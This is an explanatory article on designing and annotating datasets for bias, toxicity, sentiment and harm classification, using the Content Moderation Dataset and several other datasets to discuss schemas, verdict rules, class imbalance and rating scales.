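# Labelling text for bias, toxicity, sentiment and harm: schema design, annotators and class imbalance

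## What these labels are, with one dataset as the example

A labelled safety dataset is a collection of texts, each with one or more judgements about whether and how it is harmful. The texts may be social media posts, sentences from the news, or messages to and from a chatbot. The judgement is sometimes just "safe" or "unsafe", but it often covers several properties, such as whether the text shows bias, how toxic it is, whether its tone is positive or negative, and how much harm it could do. Researchers have built many of these datasets in the last few years. In the first systematic review of the open ones, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues describe much of the work as happening in parallel and with very different aims, from curbing biased and toxic output to assessing catastrophic risks.

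The most direct use of such a dataset is to train a safety classifier, a model that marks text as harmful or not. The classifier learns from the labelled examples to score new text, and whoever runs it picks a threshold above which a score counts as a positive. A platform might run a classifier on its users' comments. A chatbot developer might run one on users' messages and the chatbot's replies, in which case it is usually called a guard model. Developers can also use a classifier to clean training data before training a language model, by scoring the documents gathered from the web and dropping those above the threshold.

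Testers also use labelled texts to score models. They hide the labels, run a classifier over the texts and count how often its answers match. They can also give the texts to a chatbot and judge its replies. *GuardEval* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard test, for language models that act as moderators. When a classifier's training and test texts come from the same labelling effort, the classifier learns the mistakes in the labels and is then marked correct for repeating them.

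### Terms

A dataset's *schema* is the set of questions that annotators answer about each text and the answers they can choose from. Each question is an *axis*, such as toxicity or harm. If the answers on an axis are ordered, each one is a *level*. A toxicity axis might have the levels none, mild and high. An *annotator* is the person or language model that assigns the labels. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, an article about a survey of the field, mentions a project in which three language models independently labelled text for media bias. A majority vote among the three produced more than 48,000 labels.

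A *gold label* is the single label that a text keeps after the dataset's makers merge the annotators' ratings. If three annotators rate a comment's toxicity as none, mild and mild, a majority vote makes the gold label mild, even though one annotator disagreed.

*Prevalence* is the share of texts in a collection that carry a given label. It varies between collections. Insults might make up a tenth of a research dataset but a far smaller share of the comments on a gardening forum. A *class* is any one of the possible answers, and a *rare class* is one with few examples. *Class imbalance* means that some classes have many more texts than others, which can make accuracy misleading. If 95 of 100 texts are harmless, a classifier that always answers "harmless" is 95% accurate but finds none of the five harmful texts.

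### One label, several labels, or one level on each axis

Datasets arrange their labels in three ways whose names are easy to mix up. In a *multi-class* set-up, each text gets exactly one of K labels. For example, Raza's *Navigating News Narratives* (2023), a large corpus for studying media bias, labels each text as neutral, slightly biased or highly biased.

A *multi-label* set-up asks a separate yes/no question for each label, so a text can have any number of labels, including none. OpenAI's moderation service works this way, according to Raza, Bamgbose and colleagues in *Safe and Responsible Large Language Model Development* (2024). It returns a probability and a yes or no for each of eleven categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm and violence, so one threatening racist message can get a yes in several. K yes/no labels allow 2^K combinations, or 2,048 for eleven categories.

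In a *multi-output* set-up, the annotator gives one answer on each of several axes. The Content Moderation Dataset (CMD), which Raza and colleagues introduced in the same paper, has four axes, which are bias, toxicity, sentiment and harm. These have 2, 3, 3 and 3 possible answers respectively, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 possible combinations. Much of the literature calls this multi-label too, which is reasonable because each text gets several labels.

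The difference matters once someone trains a model. Multi-label classification software takes yes/no labels, so a developer might turn every possible answer in CMD into its own yes/no label, such as "toxicity: mild" or "toxicity: high". That makes 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 11 labels and, again, 2,048 combinations, of which only 54 make sense. The model could then mark one text as both mildly and highly toxic. The developer could instead treat each of the 54 combinations as a class in a single multi-class list. That rules out contradictions, but it leaves an average of about 370 texts per class, and some combinations, such as positive tone with high harm, probably have almost none. A cleaner solution is a model with a separate block of outputs for each axis, which picks one answer per block.

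### The Content Moderation Dataset

Raza and colleagues built CMD to train a chatbot based on Llama 2, Meta's open language model, to rewrite unsafe sentences as harmless ones with the same core message. In a later revision of the paper, the original test texts have a toxicity score of 57.8% and the rewrites by the best version of the model 5.5%, as measured by Perspective, an automated rating service for online comments. The training required pairing unsafe texts with harmless rewrites, and the labels on the four axes seem to play little part in it. The labels matter to anyone who uses CMD to train or test a safety classifier. CMD is a useful example for that purpose because its schema mixes a yes/no axis with graded ones and the paper gives the count for every answer.

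The texts come from the corpus behind *Navigating News Narratives*. Raza assembled it from news feeds on subjects such as climate, occupations and religion, and from datasets that other researchers had labelled, including two sets of online comments from public competitions on detecting toxicity. The corpus also has its own labels, produced through active learning, a loop in which people labelled some texts, a partly automatic method extended the labels to more, and people checked the results. The copy in the Vector Institute's *Newsmediabias* collection on Hugging Face has 3.72 million records.

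Raza and colleagues drew 20,000 English texts from this corpus, aiming for a spread across the risks they wanted to cover. The median text is 44 words long and the longest is 1,108. These figures may mix originals and rewrites, because they cover 16,614 texts, exactly twice the 8,307 in the paper's table on how far the rewrites differ from the originals.

The fifteen volunteer annotators included five experts, from computer science, social science, psychology and statistics, who each mentored three students. The volunteers first took a test on the written guidelines, which include a long list of groups that a text might target, from races and religions to vegetarians and technophobes. A majority vote set each gold label, and experts settled disputes and unclear cases. The annotators also marked the offending words, named any target, and wrote the harmless version.

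The schema has four axes. The last column of the table gives the labels for one published example, "Women are not as good in STEM fields as men."

| Axis | What the annotators judged | Possible answers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | Favouritism or prejudice towards people, groups or ideas | no, yes | yes |
| Toxicity | Aggressive, insulting or disrespectful language | none, mild, high | none |
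| Sentiment | Tone, with attention to negative stereotypes | negative, neutral, positive | negative |
| Harm | Potential to cause distress, or support for violence | low, medium, high | medium |

In this entry, the target is women, the biased words are "not as good", and the harmless version is "People of all genders can excel in STEM fields". The original sentence contains no insult or threat, so its toxicity is none. A dataset that labelled only toxicity would have missed the bias, which is a good reason to have more than one axis.

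Another published example, a complaint that millennials are too sensitive and don't understand real work, has the toxicity label "yes", which the schema does not allow. The error may be in the paper and not in the data, but this is easy to check before training a model.

### The published counts

Each text also has an overall label, unsafe or benign, which a rule computes from the four axes. The counts below come from Raza and colleagues, and the shares are calculated from those counts.

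| Axis | Answer | Texts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | no | 14,227 | 71.1% |
| | yes | 5,772 | 28.9% |
| Toxicity | none | 12,040 | 60.2% |
| | mild | 5,293 | 26.5% |
| | high | 2,666 | 13.3% |
| Sentiment | negative | 9,028 | 45.1% |
| | neutral | 8,370 | 41.9% |
| | positive | 2,601 | 13.0% |
| Harm | low | 14,151 | 70.8% |
| | medium | 3,932 | 19.7% |
| | high | 1,915 | 9.6% |
| Overall | unsafe | 10,359 | 51.8% |
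| | benign | 9,640 | 48.2% |

The counts add up to 19,999 for most axes and 19,998 for harm, one or two short of 20,000. On bias, toxicity and harm, the most common label is the harmless one, and it covers at least 60% of the texts. On sentiment, the most common label is negative and the rare one is positive, so a rare class need not be a harmful one. The counts also treat each axis separately, so they don't show how many of the 1,915 texts with high harm are also among the 2,666 with high toxicity.

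The later revision of the preprint, which adds tests on newer Llama models, has the same four axes and the same eleven counts. It omits the overall label from both the schema and the counts, and reports a team of 20 volunteers, with four students per expert instead of three. The paper then appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* as *Developing Safe and Responsible Large Language Model* (2025). Its abstract describes the dataset as unsafe examples with safe variations, which matches the dataset's original purpose. Anyone who wants to use the overall label should check that their copy of the data has it.

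Counts like these are skewed partly because harmful text is a small fraction of what people write in most places, and the gravest kinds are rarer still, so even a representative sample would be imbalanced. The rest of the skew comes from the dataset's design. Its makers choose where to sample and how hard to look for harmful text. They also choose the levels. High toxicity covers 13% of CMD, but a single "toxic" level combining mild and high would cover 40%. Finally, they choose the rules for merging ratings and labels. Because of these rules, CMD's overall label can be "unsafe" for 52% of the texts even though bias, toxicity above none, and harm above low each apply to at most 40%.

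## Choosing what to label

Before labelling begins, a dataset's makers decide which properties to label and define each one. CMD's labels cover bias (prejudice or favouritism), toxicity (hostile language), sentiment (tone) and harm (the potential to cause distress or violence).

A racist threat does badly on all four axes. In many other texts the properties come apart, as in these invented examples:

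| Text | Bias | Toxicity | Sentiment | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Asian students are so polite and so good at maths." | yes | none | positive | low |
| "My father died last night and I can't stop crying." | no | none | negative | low |
| "Happy birthday, you ugly old bastard. We love you!" | no | mild | positive | low |
| "Once you feel better, you can stop taking your insulin." | no | none | neutral | high |

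Some of these labels are debatable. An annotator could reasonably label the birthday message non-toxic, since the insult is affectionate, or rate the stereotype's harm as medium. The insulin advice could kill someone, and a filter for rude or angry language would miss it.

Real data also includes toxic text with a positive tone. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (Kaur, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) labels 2,396 half-minute segments of Punjabi songs. Its schema, much like CMD's, has a yes/no toxicity axis, a severity level for toxic segments, a separate sentiment axis and eight categories such as violence and misogyny. Of the 705 toxic segments, 70% have positive sentiment and 14% negative. Negative segments are less likely to be toxic than positive ones (23% against 31%). The annotators often disagreed about sentiment, and songs are an unusual case because many of these lyrics celebrate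 violence. Angry insults probably make up a larger share of the toxic text in online comments. Still, a schema that treats all toxic text as negative would be wrong about most of the toxic segments in this collection.

CMD's sentiment axis is harder to interpret. Raza and colleagues list stereotyping as one of their four risks, but the schema has no axis for it. The annotation guidelines define stereotypes as sweeping generalisations about a group and connect them to negative sentiment, but do not define neutral or positive. Annotators could therefore have labelled either tone or stereotyping. Most seem to have labelled tone, since 9,028 texts are marked negative and only 5,772 biased, which leaves at least 3,256 that are negative but not biased.

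### Similar names, different definitions

The same word can mean different things in two datasets. Kaur and colleagues count references to drugs and gangs as toxic. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a paper on language models that moderate harmful content, uses "toxic" for vulgar or profane text, whether or not it is abusive. Definitions of "offensive" also differ. OLID, a widely used set of English tweets, defines profanity as offensive even when it has no target. In *AustroTox* (2024), a dataset of Austrian German forum comments, a comment is offensive only if it disparages someone or something or incites hate or violence. Annotators mark vulgar words separately, in both offensive and harmless comments. The birthday message would probably be offensive in OLID and harmless in AustroTox.

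Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the label definitions and texts of six datasets. Waseem and Hovy's dataset counts any tweet with a racial or sexist slur as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues' requires hatred of a group or an intention to demean its members, and labels much other use of slurs "offensive". To compare the texts, Fortuna and colleagues turned each one into a list of numbers that reflects the meanings of its words, then averaged the lists for each label. Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" tweets were closer to the "toxic" comments from a Wikipedia dataset than to the "misogynous" tweets from another Twitter dataset. These averages also reflect topic and writing style, but shared style should have brought the two sets of tweets closer together.

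However, a definition does not determine the labels by itself. In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers re-label texts from three of those datasets using one of five definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, or any of the four. The worked examples in the instructions stayed the same throughout. The researchers also trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against both the original and new labels. A classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' hate speech labels was 82% accurate on the original labels of other texts from the same dataset, but its accuracy on the new labels was 75% under the toxicity definition and 64% under the hate speech definition.

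That last figure is surprising, because the hate speech definition came from Davidson and colleagues' own paper. The 18-point drop must therefore have another cause, such as different annotators or a different task. The experiment may also understate the effect of definitions, since annotators can follow the examples and ignore the definition. Anyone combining two datasets should therefore compare the labels on a shared sample of texts as well as read both definitions.

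### Perspective API

The most influential definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make people leave a discussion." Since 2017, Jigsaw has run Perspective API, which developers use to score short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for related attributes such as insult, threat and profanity.

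*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and finds several problems with this definition. The definition requires a comment to be rude and to drive people away, but Jigsaw's instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. The model therefore learned a broader idea of toxicity than the one its users read about. The second condition is also doubtful. In one experiment the paper cites, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, which suggests that some toxic text keeps people reading.

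Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers re-scored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

The service will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Researchers will still be able to study how it behaved, because Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. But they won't be able to score new text or repeat the Perspective measurements of the rewriting model that Raza and colleagues trained on CMD.

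### Four ways to arrange the questions

After settling the definitions, the makers of a dataset have to decide how to arrange the labels. The simplest arrangement is a flat list of yes/no labels. For a public competition, Jigsaw released about 160,000 Wikipedia comments with six of them: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A flat list is easy to train on, since each label becomes one output of the model, but it doesn't keep the labels consistent. The other five labels are supposed to be subtypes of "toxic", but Fortuna and colleagues found 317 comments labelled "obscene" but not "toxic", as well as 301 insults, 54 cases of identity hate and 22 threats that also lacked the "toxic" label. Some of the obscene comments may be labelled correctly, because people can swear without attacking anyone, a case AustroTox allows for, but it is harder to justify labelling a threat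 as non-toxic. "Severe toxic" is a level of toxicity and would fit better on an ordered scale.

A hierarchical schema rules out such contradictions because annotators answer some questions only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. OLID, a dataset of more than 14,000 tweets, has three layers. Annotators decide whether a tweet is offensive, then whether the offence has a target, then what type of target it is, so a tweet can't be labelled as targeted unless it is also labelled offensive. However, a mistake in the first layer removes all the labels below it. If an annotator reads a polite stereotype as harmless, the dataset won't include a label for the group it was about.

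Dataset makers can also ask annotators about several facets of a text separately. *It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, 2022) did this with 40,136 US and UK tweets about immigration. The aim was to separate rudeness from attacks on people's rights and equality, which a single "hateful" label tends to mix.

| Group | Facet | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incivility | outrage | 6,743 |
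| | insults | 5,040 |
| | profanity | 4,074 |
| | character assassination | 3,436 |
| Intolerance | discrimination | 10,437 |
| | hostility | 2,699 |
| Neither | no label | 22,007 |

The 18,129 tweets with at least one label average about 1.8 labels each, so the facets often overlap. The most common facet is discrimination, which a filter for swearing would often miss. Bianchi and colleagues tested two existing models on these tweets, one trained to detect hate and one trained on a dataset about hatred of women and immigrants. Both detected discrimination fairly well but did poorly on hostility, the more serious kind of intolerance.

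Bianchi and colleagues' best model reached an average F1 of 0.77 across the labels. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.) They also tested their models on HatEval, a dataset with a single hateful/not hateful label, by counting a tweet as hateful if the model predicted discrimination, hostility or intolerance in general. The best scored 0.65, against 0.52 for an earlier model trained on HatEval's own data. They take this as evidence that detailed labels improve performance. That may be true, but their training tweets also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the detailed labels contributed.

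Their annotators labelled hateful speech, dehumanisation, serious threats or harassment, and threats to democracy. Each turned out to be too rare to train on, so the researchers later merged them into a single "hostility" label. They warn that annotators might have judged the tweets differently if asked about hostility directly. They also published the original labels, so others can undo the merger. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) re-annotated three toxicity datasets with several labels per text and found that the extra labels did not guarantee better agreement between annotators.

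A question tree has early exits that save annotators from answering detailed questions about plainly harmless or merely rude text. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, used one for Reddit comments in six languages, which annotators read in their original threads. It works as follows:

1. The annotator decides whether the comment might be toxic, and whether it is a reasoned reply to the previous comment. Two "no" answers end the task.
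2. The annotator decides whether the comment is toxic only because of its words, such as slurs or name-calling. "Yes" ends the task.
3. The annotator looks for a toxic implication, stated or unstated. If there is none, the task ends.
4. The annotator writes the implication down and answers questions about it, such as who it is about, whether it is positive or negative, and whether the author seems to believe it or want it to happen.

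Because of these exits, few texts reach the last step. In a test set of just under 3,000 comments, all three annotators found a toxic implication in only 205, or about 7%, even though a language model had already picked out threads likely to contain toxicity. Annotators gave different answers about those comments, partly because one comment can imply several things. The researchers closely checked 47 English comments and found that the annotators' answers were identical between 34% and 82% of the time, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected slips and counted different answers as agreement when both were right, agreement was at least 72% on every question.

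The detailed answers can be converted into the labels of other schemas. For example, a text that expresses an intention to put someone in a bad situation in the future can be labelled a threat. A flattering claim about a group can be labelled toxic if an expert would reject it as false. That rule would help catch the stereotype about maths, which a search for negative statements would miss.

Labelling separate facets is probably the best default for a safety dataset, because rudeness, prejudice and danger vary independently. A tree of questions makes sense when the later ones are slow to answer. The dataset then needs to record "not asked" separately from "no", or a classifier will learn that every text that left the tree early has none of the later properties. Kaur and colleagues do this in PGT-FG by giving severity a special code when a segment is non-toxic.

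### Hazard categories

Guard models for chatbots often sort text by type of hazard, such as violence or self-harm. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, has 6 risk categories, while the later Aegis Guard and WildGuard each have 13. BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and chatbot answers, also uses categories of harm, and the industry consortium MLCommons organises its AILuminate safety benchmark by hazard. Developers revise their category lists between versions, so anyone who reuses the labels should note which version they came from.

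A hazard list would suit the insulin advice if it had a category for dangerous medical claims. With CMD's harm axis, annotators can give that text a high level of harm but can't record what kind of harm it is. A plain list of hazards has no measure of severity. Harms missing from the list also get labelled as safe, which is one reason to add a category for other harms, as Kaur and colleagues did.

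### From several axes to one verdict

Someone who runs a classifier usually needs a single decision, such as whether to block a message. A verdict rule computes that decision from the answers on each axis. An "any" rule marks a text unsafe if at least one axis shows a problem. An "all" rule does so only if every axis shows one. A maximum-severity rule uses only the most severe answer, and a weighted-sum rule adds the weighted scores of all the answers and compares the total with a threshold.

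These rules give very different results on the four invented texts. For the severity and weighted rules in the table, "no", "none" and "low" score 0; "yes", "mild" and "medium" score 1; and "high" scores 2.

| A text is unsafe if it has ... | Stereotype | Grief | Birthday insult | Insulin advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any bias, toxicity or harm above low | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
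| any of those, or negative sentiment | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| all of bias, toxicity and harm above low | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| a maximum score of 2 | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| a weighted sum of at least 1, with weights of ⅓ each | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| any bias, toxicity or harm above low, together with negative sentiment | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The weighted sum passes the insulin advice because its zero scores for bias and toxicity offset its high score for harm. The advice gets 2 × ⅓ = 0.67, while a text with bias, mild toxicity and medium harm gets 1. Giving harm twice the weight of each other axis (¼, ¼ and ½) raises the advice's score to 1, which makes it unsafe. Any such sum also treats high harm as exactly twice as bad as medium harm, but an ordered scale only ranks the levels. For a safety classifier, maximum severity is usually easier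 to defend because low scores on the other axes can't offset a very serious problem on one.

### CMD's overall label

Raza and colleagues describe CMD's overall label as a weighted average of the four axes but give no weights. The formula they print is a logical rule, under which a text is unsafe if "any of Bias, Toxicity, Harm is not Low, and Sentiment is Negative".

Only harm has an answer called "low", so the rule can be read in two ways. If "low" means the most harmless answer on each axis, the rule is the one in the last row of the table above. It can then mark at most 9,028 texts unsafe, because only that many have negative sentiment. If the rule is taken literally, a bias answer of "no" is also "not low", so the first half of the rule is always true and exactly 9,028 texts are unsafe. The paper reports 10,359 unsafe texts, which is 1,331 more than either reading allows. The 6,000-text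 test set has the same problem, with 3,108 unsafe texts but only 2,708 negative ones.

Perhaps the "and" should be an "or", so that a problem on any of the four axes makes a text unsafe. That fits the totals, but it makes every negative text unsafe, even one that only expresses grief. Negative texts would then make up 87% of the unsafe class. A model that detected negative tone perfectly, but could not detect bias, toxicity or harm, would be 93% accurate on the overall label, and its developer might believe it had learned to detect unsafe text.

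The totals also fit a rule that leaves out sentiment and counts a text as unsafe if it has any bias, toxicity or harm above low. That rule would give between 7,959 unsafe texts, if the three problems overlapped as much as possible, and 19,578, if they never overlapped. A weighted average could also fit, with suitable weights. The three examples in the paper don't show which rule was used, because all of them are biased, negative and at least moderately harmful, and so would be unsafe under every candidate rule.

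Anyone whose copy of CMD has the overall label can check this by looking for a benign text with negative sentiment, since a single one would rule out the "any of four" reading. It is safer to ignore the published label and compute a new one from the axes, leaving sentiment out. In the Punjabi songs, requiring negative sentiment would leave only 96 of the 705 toxic segments unsafe, and treating negative sentiment as unsafe in itself would add 329 segments that the annotators judged non-toxic.

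### Merging datasets into safe and unsafe

Verdict rules become even more important when researchers combine datasets whose annotators answered different questions. Machlovi and colleagues merged ten datasets, with 236,738 texts in the training portion, and turned every original label into "safe" or "unsafe". The shares of unsafe text vary enormously between the sources:

| Source | What its makers labelled | Texts | Unsafe |
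| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoEmotions | 27 emotions in Reddit comments | 48,823 | 0% |
| Stormfront | hate in posts from a white supremacist forum | 9,750 | 11.1% |
| Peace and Violence | force or peace in tweets about protests | 2,822 | 35.0% |
| Hate Offensive | hateful or offensive tweets | 35,014 | 83.3% |
| Slur | how Reddit comments use slurs | 36,050 | 98.2% |

These five are half of the collection. GoEmotions provides 38% of the safe texts, and the slur dataset provides 33% of the unsafe ones. A classifier can therefore get many answers right by recognising which dataset a text came from.

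Some of the resulting labels are odd. The "force" label on the protest tweets became "unsafe", so a tweet reporting that police fired more tear gas at a crowd is now labelled unsafe. The unsafe class also includes words that can be slurs but are used in a second, harmless meaning. Machlovi and colleagues decided to treat anger as safe unless it was tied to a protected group, but every GoEmotions comment ended up safe, so the exception seems never to have applied. Under the "any of four" reading of CMD, many of these angry comments would be unsafe.

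Machlovi and colleagues trained a model called SafePhi on the merged data. Its average F1 over the two classes was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.74 for Llama Guard. Part of the gap arises because SafePhi learned these particular conversion rules from examples labelled safe and unsafe, while the other two follow their own definitions. They kept each of the 49 original classes as a subcategory, so users can move the protest tweets or the harmless slur words back to "safe" before training.

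## Setting the levels

After choosing the axes, the makers of a dataset decide how finely to record each one. They can ask annotators for a yes or no, a level, a number or a comparison with other texts. The table shows how each method might record the toxicity of an invented comment, "Only an idiot would vote for this."

| Method | What the annotator does | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | Decides whether the comment is toxic | yes |
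| Ordered levels | Picks none, mild or high | mild |
| Numeric score | Gives a number from 0 to 100 | 35 |
| Comparison | Picks the most and least toxic of four comments | neither |

A yes/no question is quick to answer, but it puts an insult in the same class as a death threat. Ordered levels separate the two, but they add another boundary for annotators to disagree about. Numeric scores allow finer distinctions, but few people could explain why a comment deserves 35 and not 40. Annotators can compare texts with each other without drawing any boundaries, but this only ranks the texts, so someone still has to decide which ones are bad enough to remove.

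### Ordered levels are not numbers

CMD's harm levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Software usually stores such levels as 0, 1 and 2, so people may be tempted to average them.

Suppose three annotators rate text A as low, low and high, and all three rate text B as medium. With the codes 0, 1 and 2, A averages 0.67 and B averages 1, so B looks more harmful. Someone who thinks high harm is far worse than medium could use the codes 0, 1 and 5, which keep the same order. A then averages 1.67 and looks more harmful than B, so the comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of codes. The median, or middle rating, is low for A and medium for B under both sets of codes, because it uses only the order of the levels. But the median also hides the one high rating for A, which is a reason to keep the individual ratings.

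In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue for ranking the severity of AI harms instead of giving it numeric values, because exact scores are often arbitrary or inconsistent. They note that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, often rate the same incident differently. However, people who disagree on a number may also disagree on a level. Anyone who averages ordinal ratings can at least repeat the calculation with different numbers assigned to the levels and see whether the conclusion holds.

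### Written anchors

An anchor is a description or example of what belongs at a level. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), a paper on how classifiers inherit bias from their annotators, reproduces the question that crowdworkers answered about comments on Wikipedia's talk pages. A "toxic" comment was rude and somewhat likely to make the annotator leave a discussion, and a "very toxic" one was hateful or aggressive and very likely to do so. These anchors depend on the annotator's own reaction, so a thick-skinned annotator and a sensitive one could both follow the instructions and choose different levels.

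Concrete cases leave less room for this. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, rated chatbots' answers to 200 real questions from patients on a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 5 (life-threatening). The ratings measure how much harm a patient could suffer by acting on the answer. The rubric covers six kinds of risky language, each with its own anchors. These are the anchors for instructions about treatment:

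| Severity | What the chatbot tells the patient to do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Use a harmless remedy, such as a saline rinse |
| 2 | Take a routine over-the-counter medicine, such as an antihistamine |
| 3 | Start a prescription medicine, such as one for blood pressure, without a doctor's confirmation |
| 4 | Change the dose of a prescribed medicine, or follow an instruction that involves a high-risk medicine, a child or a pregnancy |
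| 5 | Do something that could be fatal, such as stopping insulin |

Under this rubric, the invented advice to stop taking insulin once you feel better gets a 5.

Three language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5) used the rubric to rate 1,200 answers. Doshi measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha for severity was 0.71 for doses and 0.53 for treatment instructions, but only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for mentions of high-risk medicines. The prompt listed these medicines, but a mention counted only if it came with something like a dose or an instruction, and the models agreed just as poorly on whether a qualifying mention was present. Severity anchors can't fix a disagreement about whether there is anything to rate. Doshi did not test the same models without anchors,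 so the experiment doesn't show how much the anchors helped.

Doshi describes severity as ordinal, so takes the maximum rating across the six kinds of language instead of the sum. But the rating for each kind is an average over the three models. An answer that one model rates life-threatening (5) and the other two rate harmless (0) therefore averages 1.67, the same as one that all three rate slightly risky (1, 2 and 2).

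The bottom of a scale needs an anchor too. CMD's toxicity axis starts at "none", but its harm axis starts at "low", so a weather report and a slightly distressing text both belong in the lowest harm level. Anyone who needs harmless examples can't simply take the 14,151 low-harm texts.

### Severity and the number of people who object

Some numeric scores come from counting how many annotators chose a label. Jigsaw ran a competition with 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that about 50 English-language news sites used. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) describes how up to ten people rated each comment as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". The comment's toxicity score is the share of them who chose "toxic" or "very toxic".

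This score treats "toxic" and "very toxic" as the same answer, so it mixes how bad a comment is with how many people object to it. Here are three invented comments with ten ratings each:

| Comment | Very toxic | Toxic | Hard to say | Not toxic | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A death threat in slang that half the annotators don't know | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| A sarcastic put-down | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
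| "You're an idiot." | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The threat and the put-down have the same score, though everyone who objected to the threat found it very toxic. A website that removes comments scoring above 0.7 would delete "You're an idiot" and keep the threat.

The score is still a good estimate of how likely a randomly chosen annotator is to object, which may be what a website wants to know, but it doesn't measure severity. With the counts for all four answers, a developer can calculate severity separately, for example as the share of objectors who chose "very toxic". That share is 100% for the threat and 0% for the other two comments.

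### Best-worst scaling

People often find it easier to say which of two comments is worse than to place either on a scale. *Ruddit* (2021), a dataset of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, uses a comparison method called best-worst scaling. In its usual form, it works as follows:

1. An annotator sees four comments and picks the most and the least offensive.
2. Each comment appears in several different sets of four.
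3. A comment's score is the number of times annotators picked it as most offensive, minus the number of times they picked it as least offensive, divided by the number of times they saw it.

If a comment appears eight times and annotators pick it as the most offensive five times and the least offensive once, it scores (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. When an annotator picks A as the most offensive of four comments and D as the least, that one answer ranks five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

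The scores in *Ruddit* have a split-half reliability of about 0.88. This is the correlation between two sets of scores for the same comments, each calculated from half of the ratings. A value near 1 means that repeating the work with similar annotators would give much the same scores. The scores could still be wrong, because annotators who all miss the same coded insult will miss it in both halves.

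Best-worst scores depend on what else is in the collection. Adding thousands of polite comments would raise the scores of the rude ones, so scores from two separately rated datasets are not comparable. The method can also separate the worst texts poorly when they are rare. If most sets of four contain at most one offensive comment, annotators will pick that comment whether it is an insult or a death threat, and both kinds of comment will score close to 1. A second round of comparisons among the top-scoring texts can help separate them.

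### The Rasch model behind Measuring Hate Speech

A statistical model can also turn ordinal answers into a numeric score without assuming that the levels are equally far apart. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) did this for 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 crowdworkers. Their dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, has ten questions, or items, with ordered answers on topics such as insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

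Psychologists use Rasch models to analyse exams, where a pupil's mark depends on the pupil's ability, the difficulty of the question and the strictness of the examiner. Kennedy and colleagues replaced the pupil's ability with the hatefulness of a comment. Their model puts hatefulness, difficulty and strictness on one scale:

ln(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- pₖ is the probability that an annotator gives answer k, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next answer down.
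- θ is the hatefulness of the comment.
- δ is the difficulty of the item. Violence is more difficult than insult if a comment has to be more hateful before annotators choose the higher answers.
- α is the strictness of the annotator. As with examiners, a strict annotator is reluctant to give high ratings, and so labels fewer comments as hateful.
- τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving from answer k − 1 to answer k. Because every step has its own value, the steps can differ in size.

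Take an invented comment with θ = 1 and an item about insults with δ = 0.5. The possible answers are "no", "somewhat" and "strongly", with τ₁ = −1 and τ₂ = 1. For an average annotator (α = 0), the formula gives 1 − 0.5 − 0 + 1 = 1.5 for the first step, so "somewhat" is e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely as "no". For the second step, it gives 1 − 0.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.5, so "strongly" is about 0.6 times as likely as "somewhat". Since the three probabilities must add up to 100%, they are 12%, 55% and 33%. The same calculation with a stricter annotator or a more difficult item gives the other rows:

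| Item | Annotator | No | Somewhat | Strongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insult (δ = 0.5) | average (α = 0) | 12% | 55% | 33% |
| Insult (δ = 0.5) | strict (α = 1) | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| Violence (δ = 2.5) | average (α = 0) | 60% | 37% | 3% |

In practice, researchers start with the answers and use software to find the values of θ, δ, α and τ that best explain them. If a strict annotator and a lenient one both answer "strongly", the strict annotator's answer is evidence of a more hateful comment.

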